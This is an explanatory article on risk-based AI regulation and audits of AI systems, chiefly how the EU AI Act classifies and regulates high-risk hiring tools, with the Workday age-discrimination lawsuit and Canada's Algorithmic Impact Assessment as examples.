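# Risk-based AI regulation and audits of AI systems in high-stakes uses

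## What risk-based regulation and AI audits are

Risk-based AI regulation sets legal duties for an AI system according to the harm it could do. A spam filter is subject to almost none, while software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment is subject to many. An AI audit is an independent assessment of a system against stated criteria, meant to hold someone accountable for the result. The European Union has built its AI law around tiers of risk, and New York City requires a yearly audit of automated hiring tools.

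A lawsuit over hiring software shows who is involved when such a system is in use. Derek Mobley, a job-seeker, is suing Workday, whose software employers use to sort applications. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, Mobley and four other plaintiffs over forty allege that they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were almost always rejected without an interview because its recommendation system discriminated by age. In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of a larger group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the bar for that step is low and that meeting it does not settle whether the software discriminates.

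More than 15,000 people have since joined. In November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that its customers switch on and configure the features that match a CV to a job posting or bring past applicants to a recruiter's attention.

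The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the EU AI Act's definitions, defines a provider as the person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority for anything beyond private, non-professional purposes. Workday is therefore the provider and each employer is a deployer, though an employer that builds its own ranking tool is both. The applicant is the affected person, who chose neither the tool nor its settings. The provider knows how it built the tool, the employer knows who applied and whom it hired, and the applicant usually learns only that they were rejected.

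### Duties in proportion to harm

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Under the risk-based approach described in Recital 26 of the Act, the type and content of rules should fit the intensity and scope of the risks. Legislators took this approach from older fields, which explains some of the law's odder features.

Product safety law contributed most to the EU's approach, which *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) traces to a 1985 resolution on technical standards. For most products, the manufacturer checks its own goods against the legal requirements, often using European standards, then attaches the CE mark and may sell them across the EU. A 2008 reform, the New Legislative Framework, tightened the controls. Notified bodies, organisations authorised by member states to assess products, do checks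 before sale, and public authorities monitor products once they are on the market. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats the AI Act as one module of that framework. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, likewise describes the Act as product safety legislation "at heart".

The fit is imperfect because the Act also aims to protect fundamental rights, which *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes as unusual for this kind of law. A laboratory can test whether a toy's parts come loose, but it can't establish from a ranking tool alone whether older applicants are treated lawfully, because that depends on who applies and what the employer does with the ranking. Risk is also a matter of degree, averaged over a population, whereas an employer either respects an applicant's right to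 equal treatment or breaches it.

Regulators of medicines and medical devices weigh benefit against harm. A manufacturer in the EU may sell a device with a known risk if it can show that the device's benefits outweigh that risk. The AI Act has no explicit general test of this kind.

A different idea, about how an agency spends its time, came from finance. *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) describes how regulators of banks, food, pollution and workplaces came to face more rules than they could enforce in every firm. These agencies therefore decide which harms they care about and how much risk they will tolerate, score each firm on the likelihood and impact of failure, and send inspectors where the scores are worst. In the AI Act, legislators apply the same logic at an earlier stage by sorting kinds of use into tiers that determine the duties. Both approaches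 require someone to decide which failures to tolerate, and Black and Baldwin insist that such frameworks are "not neutral, technical instruments". They wrote just after the banking crisis of 2007–9, when many people in Britain thought that risk-based supervision had failed to protect them.

The European Commission's *AI Act* sets out four tiers:

- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans nine practices outright, among them social scoring and emotion recognition at work.
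- High risk: systems such as CV-sorting software may go on sale only if they meet strict requirements, which for hiring tools apply from December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).
- Limited risk: providers and deployers mainly owe people openness, for instance about the fact that they are talking to a chatbot.
- Minimal risk: everything else, which the Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator, says is the vast majority of applications, carries no new duties.

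A system's risk tier under the Act depends largely on what its provider intends it for. A company could use the same language model to build a spam filter (minimal risk), a customer-service chatbot (limited risk) or a tool that ranks job applicants (high risk), but the Act bans selling it as a way to read employees' emotions from their faces or voices. The model's internal workings could be identical in all four products, so examining the model alone isn't enough to determine a system's tier. Evidence of the intended purpose comes from the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material, such as brochures.

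### What makes an assessment an audit

People use the word "audit" for many things, from a consultant's spreadsheet to a reporter's experiment. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define an audit as an independent assessment that measures an identified target against articulated expectations, with the aim of accountability.

To be independent, assessors only need to work separately from the engineers who built the system, and both may work for the same company. The audit must examine something specific, ideally in real use, although a close substitute is sometimes acceptable. For example, auditors of Proctorio, an exam-monitoring product, examined its underlying open-source software. A study of a hypothetical model that researchers trained for that study does not count as an audit.

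The expectations can be as loose as a set of ethical principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb that treats it as a warning sign if a tool selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. An audit is likely to miss whatever the expectations leave out. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested facial recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. It began measuring them after an outside audit called Gender Shades, and found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be falsely identified.

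Accountability distinguishes an audit from research. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) writes that accountability requires a forum, such as a regulator or the public, that can demand information, discuss it with those responsible and impose a sanction. Kun adds that the process should end in changes to the system, since the aim is better behaviour in future.

An audit can comply with a standard without achieving the standard's purpose. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied five audit reports on software that American crime laboratories use to interpret mixed DNA samples. All five could pass as compliant with the relevant standard. The standard's drafters had wanted audits to set limits on the software's use wherever it failed, but the reports avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits. Courts may still take compliance as a sign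 that the software is reliable. Critics use the term "audit washing" for the general problem of an inadequate audit lending credibility to an inadequate system.

Testing and certification overlap with audits but differ from them. A developer who measures how often a ranking tool agrees with experienced recruiters is testing it. Tests supply evidence for an audit, but the tester need not be independent, and nobody has to answer for the result. Certification ends in a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard, and an audit may come first.

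Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a high-risk system meets the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, classify it as a mix of internal and third-party audits. That classification seems too generous when the provider's own development team does the checking, because the assessment then lacks even the modest independence that Birhane and colleagues ask for.

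An impact assessment is broader and more open-ended than an audit, which compares a system's actual behaviour with a stated expectation. The organisation responsible for the system usually carries out the assessment itself, considering what the system might do to people and what trade-offs its release involves. Monitoring is continuous. Under the Act's post-market monitoring rules, providers collect and review experience from a system in use to see when it needs correcting. An auditor may rely on those records, or may find that the provider never looked at the right ones.

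This vocabulary is not settled. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examinations of the technology and "assurance" for work that also covers an organisation's processes, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls any effort to determine a system's properties, however informal, an "assessment", and uses "audit" only for a systematic examination by a qualified party.

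### Who does the auditing

The labels for auditors are worse, because writers describe the same auditor in opposite ways. Suppose a hiring-software company pays a consultancy to examine its product. Cen and Alur would call the consultancy an external auditor. Birhane and colleagues would call it internal, because it has a contract with the company. Raji and colleagues note that others would call it a third party. The contract is what matters in practice, and three plainer terms make it explicit. An internal audit comes from the organisation's own staff, a contracted audit from an auditor the organisation hires, and an outside audit from someone who has no contract with it, such as a regulator, an academic or a journalist.

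Each type of auditor has drawbacks. Internal auditors can see a great deal, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) observes that the public does not find their work credible, partly because companies rarely publish it. Contracted auditors have a name and reputation separate from the company's, but the company typically chooses and pays them. Outside auditors choose their own questions, and an outside audit exposed the gap in the government's facial recognition tests. However, they struggle to get data, and companies may retaliate against them.

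### Why a check before release is not enough

Much of product-safety law concerns whether a product is safe before it is sold. That makes sense for a kettle, which will mostly be safe in the kitchen if it is safe in the factory, but an AI system's behaviour depends far more on where it is used.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) starts from the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training in countering its errors. The failure was in how software, aircraft and crew worked together, which is why aerospace auditors test whole systems as well as components. AI evaluators mostly do not test whole systems. The paper cites a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI assessed the model and only 3% assessed the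 full system.

Employers use hiring software in many different settings. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. A ranking tool that looks fair on the provider's test data may behave differently for a hospital recruiting nurses than for a warehouse filling night shifts, because different people apply. The applicants may also change from year to year. The resulting change in performance is called drift, and it can happen even if nobody changes the code.

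How people use a system matters as much. Some recruiters treat a ranking as a hint, but others read only the top ten names, which turns a small difference in scores into a large difference in who gets an interview. The DNA software that Jin and colleagues examined is an extreme case because its output depends heavily on the analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. Even so, the audits mainly measured the software alone.

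The system itself can also change after launch, because providers issue updates and many now build on another company's model. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that lost access to Anthropic's Claude model without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. No test of Belo's product before launch could have ruled that out.

The AI Act addresses some of this by requiring a new assessment after a "substantial modification" that the original assessment did not foresee. But the definition covers changes to the system, so it excludes a shift in who applies for jobs. Detecting such a shift depends largely on monitoring, which the provider cannot do well without evidence from deployers.

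Checks before release are still useful. *Can AI be Auditable?* warns that if outside scrutiny begins only after deployment, fixes may come late and harm may spread in the meantime. An auditor can also learn a lot before release by testing a tool on invented cases, such as pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age. But invented CVs cannot show how the tool treated real applicants at a particular employer, under that employer's settings.

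For people like Mobley, the most important question is when an audit of a system in use gives the public accurate information that leads to correction. A nondisclosure agreement may keep an accurate finding from the public, and a published audit may reassure everybody even though it measured the wrong thing. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies and reviewed audits by journalists, regulators, civil society groups, law firms and consultancies. They found that only some of the audits led to the accountability they were meant to produce.

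## How a system is assigned to a risk tier

A hiring tool's duties under the EU's AI Act depend on its risk tier, so an auditor first has to know the tier. In most cases the provider decides the tier itself, before the tool goes on sale. The provider has to work out whether the tool is an AI system within the Act's scope, whether Article 5 bans it, and whether Article 6 makes it high-risk because of either the product it is part of or its intended use. A system whose use the Act lists as high-risk may still qualify for an exemption. Article 50 adds transparency duties for some systems, whether or not they are high-risk.

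Two tools that a recruiter might buy illustrate the test. One scores CVs and ranks applicants, and the other arranges interviews.

The most detailed guide to the test is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Businesses had until 23 July to suggest changes, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's commentary. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The draft still seems to be current in early December, because Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) covers developments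 up to 24 November and mentions no adoption.

### Scope and bans

The Act applies to providers who sell into the EU, wherever they are based, and to deployers located there. It also applies to companies elsewhere if their system's output is used in the EU, so it covers an American firm that ranks applicants for a job in Lyon, even if the firm's servers are in Texas. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law as amended this July, shows the main exclusions: systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, systems built solely for scientific research, and most testing before a product reaches the market.

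The product must also be an AI system, meaning a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or recommendations. A ranking tool that has learned from past hires which CVs tend to succeed easily meets this definition. A filter that applies a recruiter's rule to reject everyone without a driving licence probably does not, even though it may shut out more people. An interview scheduler that matches free slots in two calendars by fixed rules may fall outside the Act for the same reason. This example therefore assumes that the scheduler uses a language model to read candidates' replies and propose times.

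Neither tool is on Article 5's list of banned practices, but the ranking tool could be banned if it also recognized applicants' emotions. The ban on emotion recognition at work covers only systems that infer feelings or intentions from biometric data. In its draft, the European Commission counts facial expressions and typing rhythm as biometric data, but not the content of typed text. A tool that scored applicants' enthusiasm from a webcam would therefore probably be illegal, while one that scored it from their cover letters could be sold as a high-risk system. Emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons is also exempt from the ban but counts as high-risk.

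Most of the test depends on what the provider intends, but the newest ban does not require intent. It takes effect in December 2026 and covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the ban applies even if the provider never meant the system to produce such material, as long as that outcome is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place.

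### The product route

Article 6 offers two routes into the high-risk tier. The first covers AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, and Annex I lists those laws. The AI must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment. The Commission's standard example is AI used in robot-assisted surgery. If the law lets a manufacturer check its own product, this route does not make the AI inside it high-risk.

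Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety component, and this July's amendments narrowed the term. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Features that only assist users, optimise performance or add convenience do not count. However, the definition still covers components whose failure would endanger health, safety or property, so providers have to consider the effects of failure even for features they describe as conveniences.

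The amendments also moved machinery to a different part of Annex I because applying the machinery rules and the AI Act together might have produced overlaps, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. Most of the AI Act's own requirements do not apply directly to products in that part of the annex. Osborne Clarke still expects the product route to cover more systems than businesses had assumed, because the Commission interprets the conformity assessment condition broadly.

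Neither recruitment tool is a regulated product or part of one, so the provider moves on to the second route.

### The listed uses

Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including credit, insurance and public benefits), law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, the annex lists particular uses, and only those count as high-risk. The Commission can add or remove uses, subject to conditions in the Act.

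Small differences in use can determine whether a system is on the list. Software that scores a person's creditworthiness is on it, but software that scores a company's accounts is not. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo is outside the biometrics entry, but it is covered if it also searches a criminal database for that face. An accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering is acting on its own behalf, so its system does not count as law enforcement.

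For employment, the annex covers recruitment, selection and decisions about existing workers, such as promotion, dismissal and the allocation of tasks based on behaviour. The European Commission discusses several dozen examples, and the recruitment examples fall into three groups.

| Result | What the tool does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | Ranks applicants; searches social media for candidates and shortlists them; targets job adverts at particular users | It affects who gets considered, or who hears about the job |
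| Listed use, but exempt | Schedules interviews; confirms a lawyer's bar membership against an official register | It does a limited task without assessing candidates |
| Not a listed use | Flags discriminatory wording in job adverts; helps a candidate tailor a CV | It does not recruit or select anyone |

A tool's risk tier can depend more on who controls it than on how it works. An employment agency's tool that suggests vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk because the agency's suggestions determine which jobs people see. An app that ranks vacancies for a candidate and shows the results to nobody else is not on the high-risk list, even though it could use the same matching software.

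A CV-ranking tool is the Commission's first example of a high-risk recruitment system. It compares CVs with job descriptions or past hiring data and produces scores, rankings such as "top 5 candidates", or labels such as "low fit". Recruiters may override the tool, but its scores are a primary input to their decision.

### Intended purpose and human involvement

A provider's own documents are the evidence of its product's intended purpose, so the provider might hope to avoid this result by describing the product differently. The European Commission tries to prevent this in two ways.

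If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A line in the terms of service that forbids use in recruitment has no effect if the sales material shows a recruiter using the system to rank applicants. Any limits must be concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

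A provider that clearly and consistently excludes recruitment as a use can keep its tool out of the high-risk tier. If an employer then uses the tool to rank applicants anyway, the employer may take on the provider's obligations, because it has changed the tool's intended purpose. This puts the duties on the party that chose the new use, but an employer that has only pasted CVs into an office assistant may not know it has taken them on.

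The Commission holds that involving a person in the process doesn't affect whether a use is listed, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if providing it removed a system from the tier. Workday's defence in the American lawsuit would therefore not lower a ranking tool's tier in the EU.

The human role becomes relevant only when the provider claims an exemption, and then only as evidence of how modest the system's task is.

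### The exemption and how profiling removes it

Legislators recognised that some software in a listed area does little more than office work. Article 6(3) exempts a system that meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task. Sorting visa documents into fixed folders qualifies, but labelling them "useful" or "less useful" does not.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a completed report. Proposing a substantially different answer goes too far.
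- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading. It must not replace or influence the finished assessment unless a person properly reviews the case.
- It prepares the ground for an assessment. A system may find the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim, but may not recommend how to decide that claim.

All four conditions are based on the idea that the system does not materially influence the decision. In the draft, the European Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly, but it also says that a system meeting one of them needs no separate test of whether it is dangerous. An exempt system may therefore still pose some risk.

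The interview scheduler meets the first condition. The Commission calls its purpose "purely logistical" and accepts that it may handle time zones, reminders and requests for a sign-language interpreter. The ranking tool does not meet the condition, because scoring or ranking people's applications is an evaluation.

The system would not qualify for the exemption even if it met one of the conditions, because the exemption is never available to a system that profiles people. Profiling, a term the Act takes from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health, reliability or likely behaviour. Predicting from applicants' CVs who would do the job well is profiling, though simply recording their ages may not be.

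This rule affects some tools that employers might buy to make hiring fairer. The Commission discusses software that looks for bias in past hiring decisions. If the software works on anonymised records of completed decisions, it can qualify for the exemption for detecting patterns. If it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews, it profiles them and becomes high-risk. This is defensible because recruiters have rights too, but a more thorough internal check can therefore carry heavier duties than a superficial one.

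When several AI systems jointly influence a decision about an individual, the Commission treats them as one system, including when AI agents coordinate a chain of actions. Providers therefore can't avoid the test by splitting a product into parts that look harmless. The scheduler would no longer be purely logistical if it offered the best interview slots to the applicants with the highest scores, or stopped offering slots once the top ten applicants had booked.

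The hardest case in the draft is a tool that extracts information from CVs and files it in a database for recruiters to search. The European Commission regards the tool as exempt because it has no material impact on selection. That seems too confident, because if the tool fails to recognise a foreign nursing qualification, a recruiter searching for nurses won't find the applicant, even though nobody decided to reject her. A tool that searches such a database and produces a shortlist is high-risk, so whether the extraction tool is exempt may depend on whether the provider sells the two together.

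### Transparency duties

Article 50 applies where people need to be told that AI is involved, and its duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that users of interactive systems such as chatbots must be told that they are dealing with AI, and that AI-generated or altered images, video and audio need clear labels and machine-readable marks. On 20 July, the Commission published separate guidelines on these duties, which *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) describes as help for both providers and deployers.

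These duties can apply on top of the high-risk ones, even though the Act is usually pictured as a pyramid with each system on one level. If the ranking tool interviewed applicants by chat, its provider would have both sets of duties. The scheduler is in the limited-risk tier if it converses with candidates and in the minimal-risk tier if it only sends calendar invitations.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

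Canada's federal government uses a points system for its own departments. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a department that wants to automate all or part of an administrative decision to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire designed by the Treasury Board Secretariat. In its established form, the questionnaire has 65 questions that measure risk, on topics such as the data, the type of algorithm, who the decision affects and whether its effects are reversible. Another 41 questions cover mitigation, including consultation and checks for bias.

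Each answer carries points. The tool calculates the department's risk points as a percentage of the maximum and assigns one of four impact levels. A department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points has its risk score reduced by 15%.

| Impact level | Score | Peer review before launch | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system may make it |
| II | 26–50% | At least one form of expert review | The system may make it |
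| III | 51–75% | At least one form of expert review | A person must make it |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two forms of expert review | A person must make it |

A hypothetical system for screening benefit claims that scores 58% for risk would be at Level III. If the department earns 80% of the mitigation points, the score falls to 49.3% (58 × 0.85). This moves the system to Level II, where it may decide claims without a person making the final decision. At 79% of the mitigation points, the score would stay at 58%.

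In the EU, by contrast, a provider can't move a high-risk system to a lower tier through precautions such as careful testing, which help the system comply with its duties but do not remove them. An EU tier also depends on the provider's intended purpose and is normally the same for every customer, while a Canadian level applies to a particular project. Two Canadian departments could buy the same software and arrive at different levels because they use it on different people for different decisions. Assessing each project separately suits a technology whose effects depend so much on its setting, but a government can require this of its own departments more easily than of every employer in Europe.

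The percentages can also make the Canadian method look more objective than it is. People chose how many points an irreversible harm is worth and where Level III begins, and Black and Baldwin's warning that risk frameworks are not neutral applies to those choices too.

### Whether people can classify systems

In the best-known attempt to apply the EU test to real products, appliedAI, a Munich-based organisation that promotes the use of AI, classified 106 AI systems under the draft Act in 2023. It found 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not clearly classify the other 40%. The true high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, a range too wide for a legislator or a company to estimate what the law would cost.

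A later appliedAI study of 628 German start-ups had fewer unclear cases. It classified 559 start-ups (89%) and found about 142 of those (25.4%) to be high-risk. If all 69 unclassified start-ups were also high-risk, they would bring the total to roughly a third of the full sample.

The two studies do not show that classification became easier as the law settled, because their samples are too different. One consists of individual AI systems and the other of start-ups. Neither study measured how often the classifications were right, only how often someone could reach one. The high-risk rules for listed uses do not apply until December 2027, so regulators and courts have not yet produced a body of decisions to compare the classifications with.

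The Commission's examples should help with ordinary products such as CV-ranking software, but they help less with products that combine several functions. They also contain at least one mistake. The draft describes the CV-reading tool as performing a narrow procedural task but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. The tool would be exempt under either label, but the mistake suggests that even the people explaining the four conditions find them hard to distinguish.

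### Letting providers classify themselves

The provider who applies the test may be honestly confused by it, but also gains from a lenient answer. If a system is exempt, its provider avoids the high-risk requirements, and so does every employer who uses it. Employers therefore have little reason to challenge the provider's claim. Job applicants have the most to lose from a wrong classification but have no part in making it. New York City's law on hiring tools has a similar weakness, since employers decide for themselves whether it covers them.

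Under the Act, a provider that claims the exemption must write down its assessment before the system goes on sale. According to the European Commission, this record should explain what the system is for, which listed use it falls under, which of the four conditions it meets and why it does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. National market surveillance authorities can ask for the record at any time, re-examine the classification and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. They can also impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid those rules.

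Registration is the most useful of these safeguards, because an authority can't question a claim it doesn't know about. It was also the most contested. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a proposal, made during the negotiations over this year's amendments, to drop registration for exempt systems as too burdensome. The Commission's May draft, which already uses the amended deadlines, still lists the duty, so it seems to have survived.

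Even with registration, the safeguards apply only to a provider that admits its system falls under a listed use and then claims an exemption. A provider that concludes its system was never on the list has no exemption to document or register. A provider trying to avoid the rules would therefore do better to describe a ranking tool as a "talent insights dashboard" than to argue that ranking is a narrow procedural task. Under the Commission's approach to intended purpose, an authority that examined the product should reject that description, but nothing in the database would prompt an examination.

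The value of the written record is similarly limited by how often authorities ask for it, because the provider keeps it and hands it over only on request. Canadian departments also score their own systems, but the directive requires them to publish the results, so journalists and researchers can challenge an implausible answer without waiting for a regulator.

Self-classification is still reasonable, because the provider knows its product best and authorities could hardly rule on every piece of recruitment software before it went on sale. A dishonest provider would also struggle to defend a false classification in a clear case such as the CV-ranking tool, since the Commission has described almost exactly that product as high-risk. The objection is much stronger for borderline products, where a provider can resolve doubts in its own favour and an authority may struggle to show that the provider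 meant to evade the law.

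## What the EU requires of high-risk systems

A provider that accepts that its CV-ranking tool is high-risk must complete a long list of duties under the AI Act before it may sell the tool. Employers that use the tool have a shorter list, and public authorities supervise both providers and employers. The provider assesses its own tool, and the Act never requires an independent auditor to examine it. Most of the outside checks in the Act apply to biometric systems and regulated products such as medical devices.

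The duties for hiring tools apply from 2 December 2027, so their effects are still unknown. Suppose that after that date a software company sells a new ranking tool to two employers, a private logistics firm and a public hospital.

### Building the tool

Articles 9 to 15 in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text set the requirements for the system itself. The company must first identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, act on them, and repeat this process throughout the tool's life. It must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter treating the ranking as a final decision. This process covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or technical information.

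Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act does not say who decides this, so in practice the provider does. The provider must also test the tool against metrics and thresholds that it has defined in advance, but the Act sets no numbers for them. The provider might set a minimum impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group), or it might measure only how often the tool agrees with experienced recruiters. An auditor could object that the provider chose the wrong measure, but could not cite a threshold in the Act that the tool failed to meet.

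The data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The company must examine them for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. It must also state what it assumes the data measure. For example, a tool trained on past hires learns whom earlier recruiters chose, and those people did not necessarily do the job well. If the company records its assumption that past hires were good at the job, an auditor can start by checking it.

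Looking for bias can require "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin and health, which EU data protection law normally bars companies from using. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias when no other data would do. This July's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), extends the permission to deployers and to other AI systems, but does not require those it newly covers to look for bias. Anyone who relies on the permission must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, and must not give other parties access to it. Read literally, the ban on access stops a company from showing the data to an outside auditor. Age and sex are not special categories, so a company can compare older and younger applicants without this permission.

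The tool must also record events automatically. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the Act lists what the log must contain, including who verified each match. A ranking tool has to log only events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring its operation. The company could perhaps comply by logging every score without logging whether a recruiter opened the CV. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, which is short for a discrimination claim, since an applicant may need many rejections before suspecting a pattern. The technical documentation must remain available to the authorities for ten years.

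The employers learn much of what they know about the tool from its instructions. In these, the provider must state the tool's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it and the circumstances that could reduce it. The provider need only report performance for particular groups "when appropriate". The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider must work out, with help from technical standards, what that means for ranking nurses.

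Finally, the company must design the tool so that people can oversee it. Recruiters must be able to understand its limits, override its rankings and stop it. The design must also help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Two people must normally verify a remote biometric identification separately before a deployer acts on it. The Act has no equivalent rule for hiring, so a recruiter who can override the ranking may still never look at the applicants near the bottom.

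### Who checks the tool before sale

Besides making the tool comply, the company needs a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for how it designs, tests and changes its products, handles data, reports incidents and assigns responsibility to managers and staff. Good procedures should make a discriminatory ranking easier to discover, but a company can follow all of them and still sell a tool that produces one.

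The next step is the conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires most providers of listed systems to carry it out themselves, through a procedure called internal control. This procedure adds little to the Act's other requirements. According to *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the procedure, the provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation, and checks that its development process matches that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in the EU database.

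Outside assessors appear in the cases below.

| System | Who assesses it before sale | Regular outside audits after sale |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit and benefits | The provider | None |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | Only if the provider chose a notified body |
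| Other high-risk biometric systems | A notified body | Yes, of the quality management system |
| Regulated products, such as many medical devices | Whoever the product law names, often a notified body | Yes, of the quality management system, if a notified body is involved |

The provider may choose any notified body unless police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system. In that case, the public authority that supervises the market acts as the notified body.

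An assessment by a notified body is much more demanding than internal control. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the provider's training and testing data. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must run adequate tests itself. It can also examine the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after other ways of verifying conformity have failed. If it refuses a certificate, it must give detailed reasons.

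Annex VII also requires periodic audits to make sure that the provider maintains and applies its quality management system. The notified body may test the AI system again during an audit, but does not have to. It has the right to enter the premises where the provider designs, develops and tests its systems, but Annex VII does not give it the right to enter the places where customers use them. The audit report goes to the provider. The annex sets no frequency for the audits.

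An auditor could therefore visit the maker of an emotion recognition system every year, find its procedures in order, and never learn how the system affected people. This July's amendment extended the audits to regulated products but did not change what auditors examine.

The Act relies heavily on internal control because, according to its preamble, professional certifiers had built their experience in product safety, and AI used in hiring or welfare creates a different kind of risk. Requiring an outside certificate for every hiring tool would have achieved little if few assessors knew how to judge one. The preamble describes this limit on outside assessment as suitable at least for an initial phase, and Article 43 lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure to the other listed uses. Before doing so, the Commission must consider how well internal control has worked and whether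 notified bodies have enough capacity. The first will be hard to judge if nobody outside the companies has regularly checked the results.

Assessment capacity is already a concern, and the European Union's reasons for the amendment include delays in setting up conformity assessment at national level. Notified bodies that already work under certain product laws may temporarily assess AI in those products without first obtaining a separate designation under the AI Act, but they must apply for one by 28 January 2028. This makes sense for an organisation that has certified medical devices for years, though experience with infusion pumps alone does not equip it to assess a diagnostic model.

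### Standards that turn general duties into tests

Terms such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" are hard to test, so the EU usually has European standards organisations write the technical detail. Once the Commission cites one of their standards in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, it becomes a harmonised standard. A provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

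A provider may comply without following the standard, but then has to prove that its own method is good enough. Most companies will probably prefer to follow the standard. The people who write standards therefore settle many questions that the legislators left open, including what evidence of fairness a hiring tool needs.

The standards organisations missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for the AI standards. The first draft to reach public consultation, dated 30 October 2025, concerned quality management. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, describes how the draft turns Article 17 into controls that an organisation can put in place and audit. Providers cannot rely on the standard for a presumption of conformity until the standards organisations adopt it and the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

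Quality management was perhaps the easiest subject to standardise, since companies in many industries already work to such standards. But a presumption of conformity for a company's procedures does not extend to the accuracy of its tool or the quality of its data. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has issued a guide to quality management with practical recommendations to use until the standards are ready. The guide has no legal force, so following it creates no presumption of conformity.

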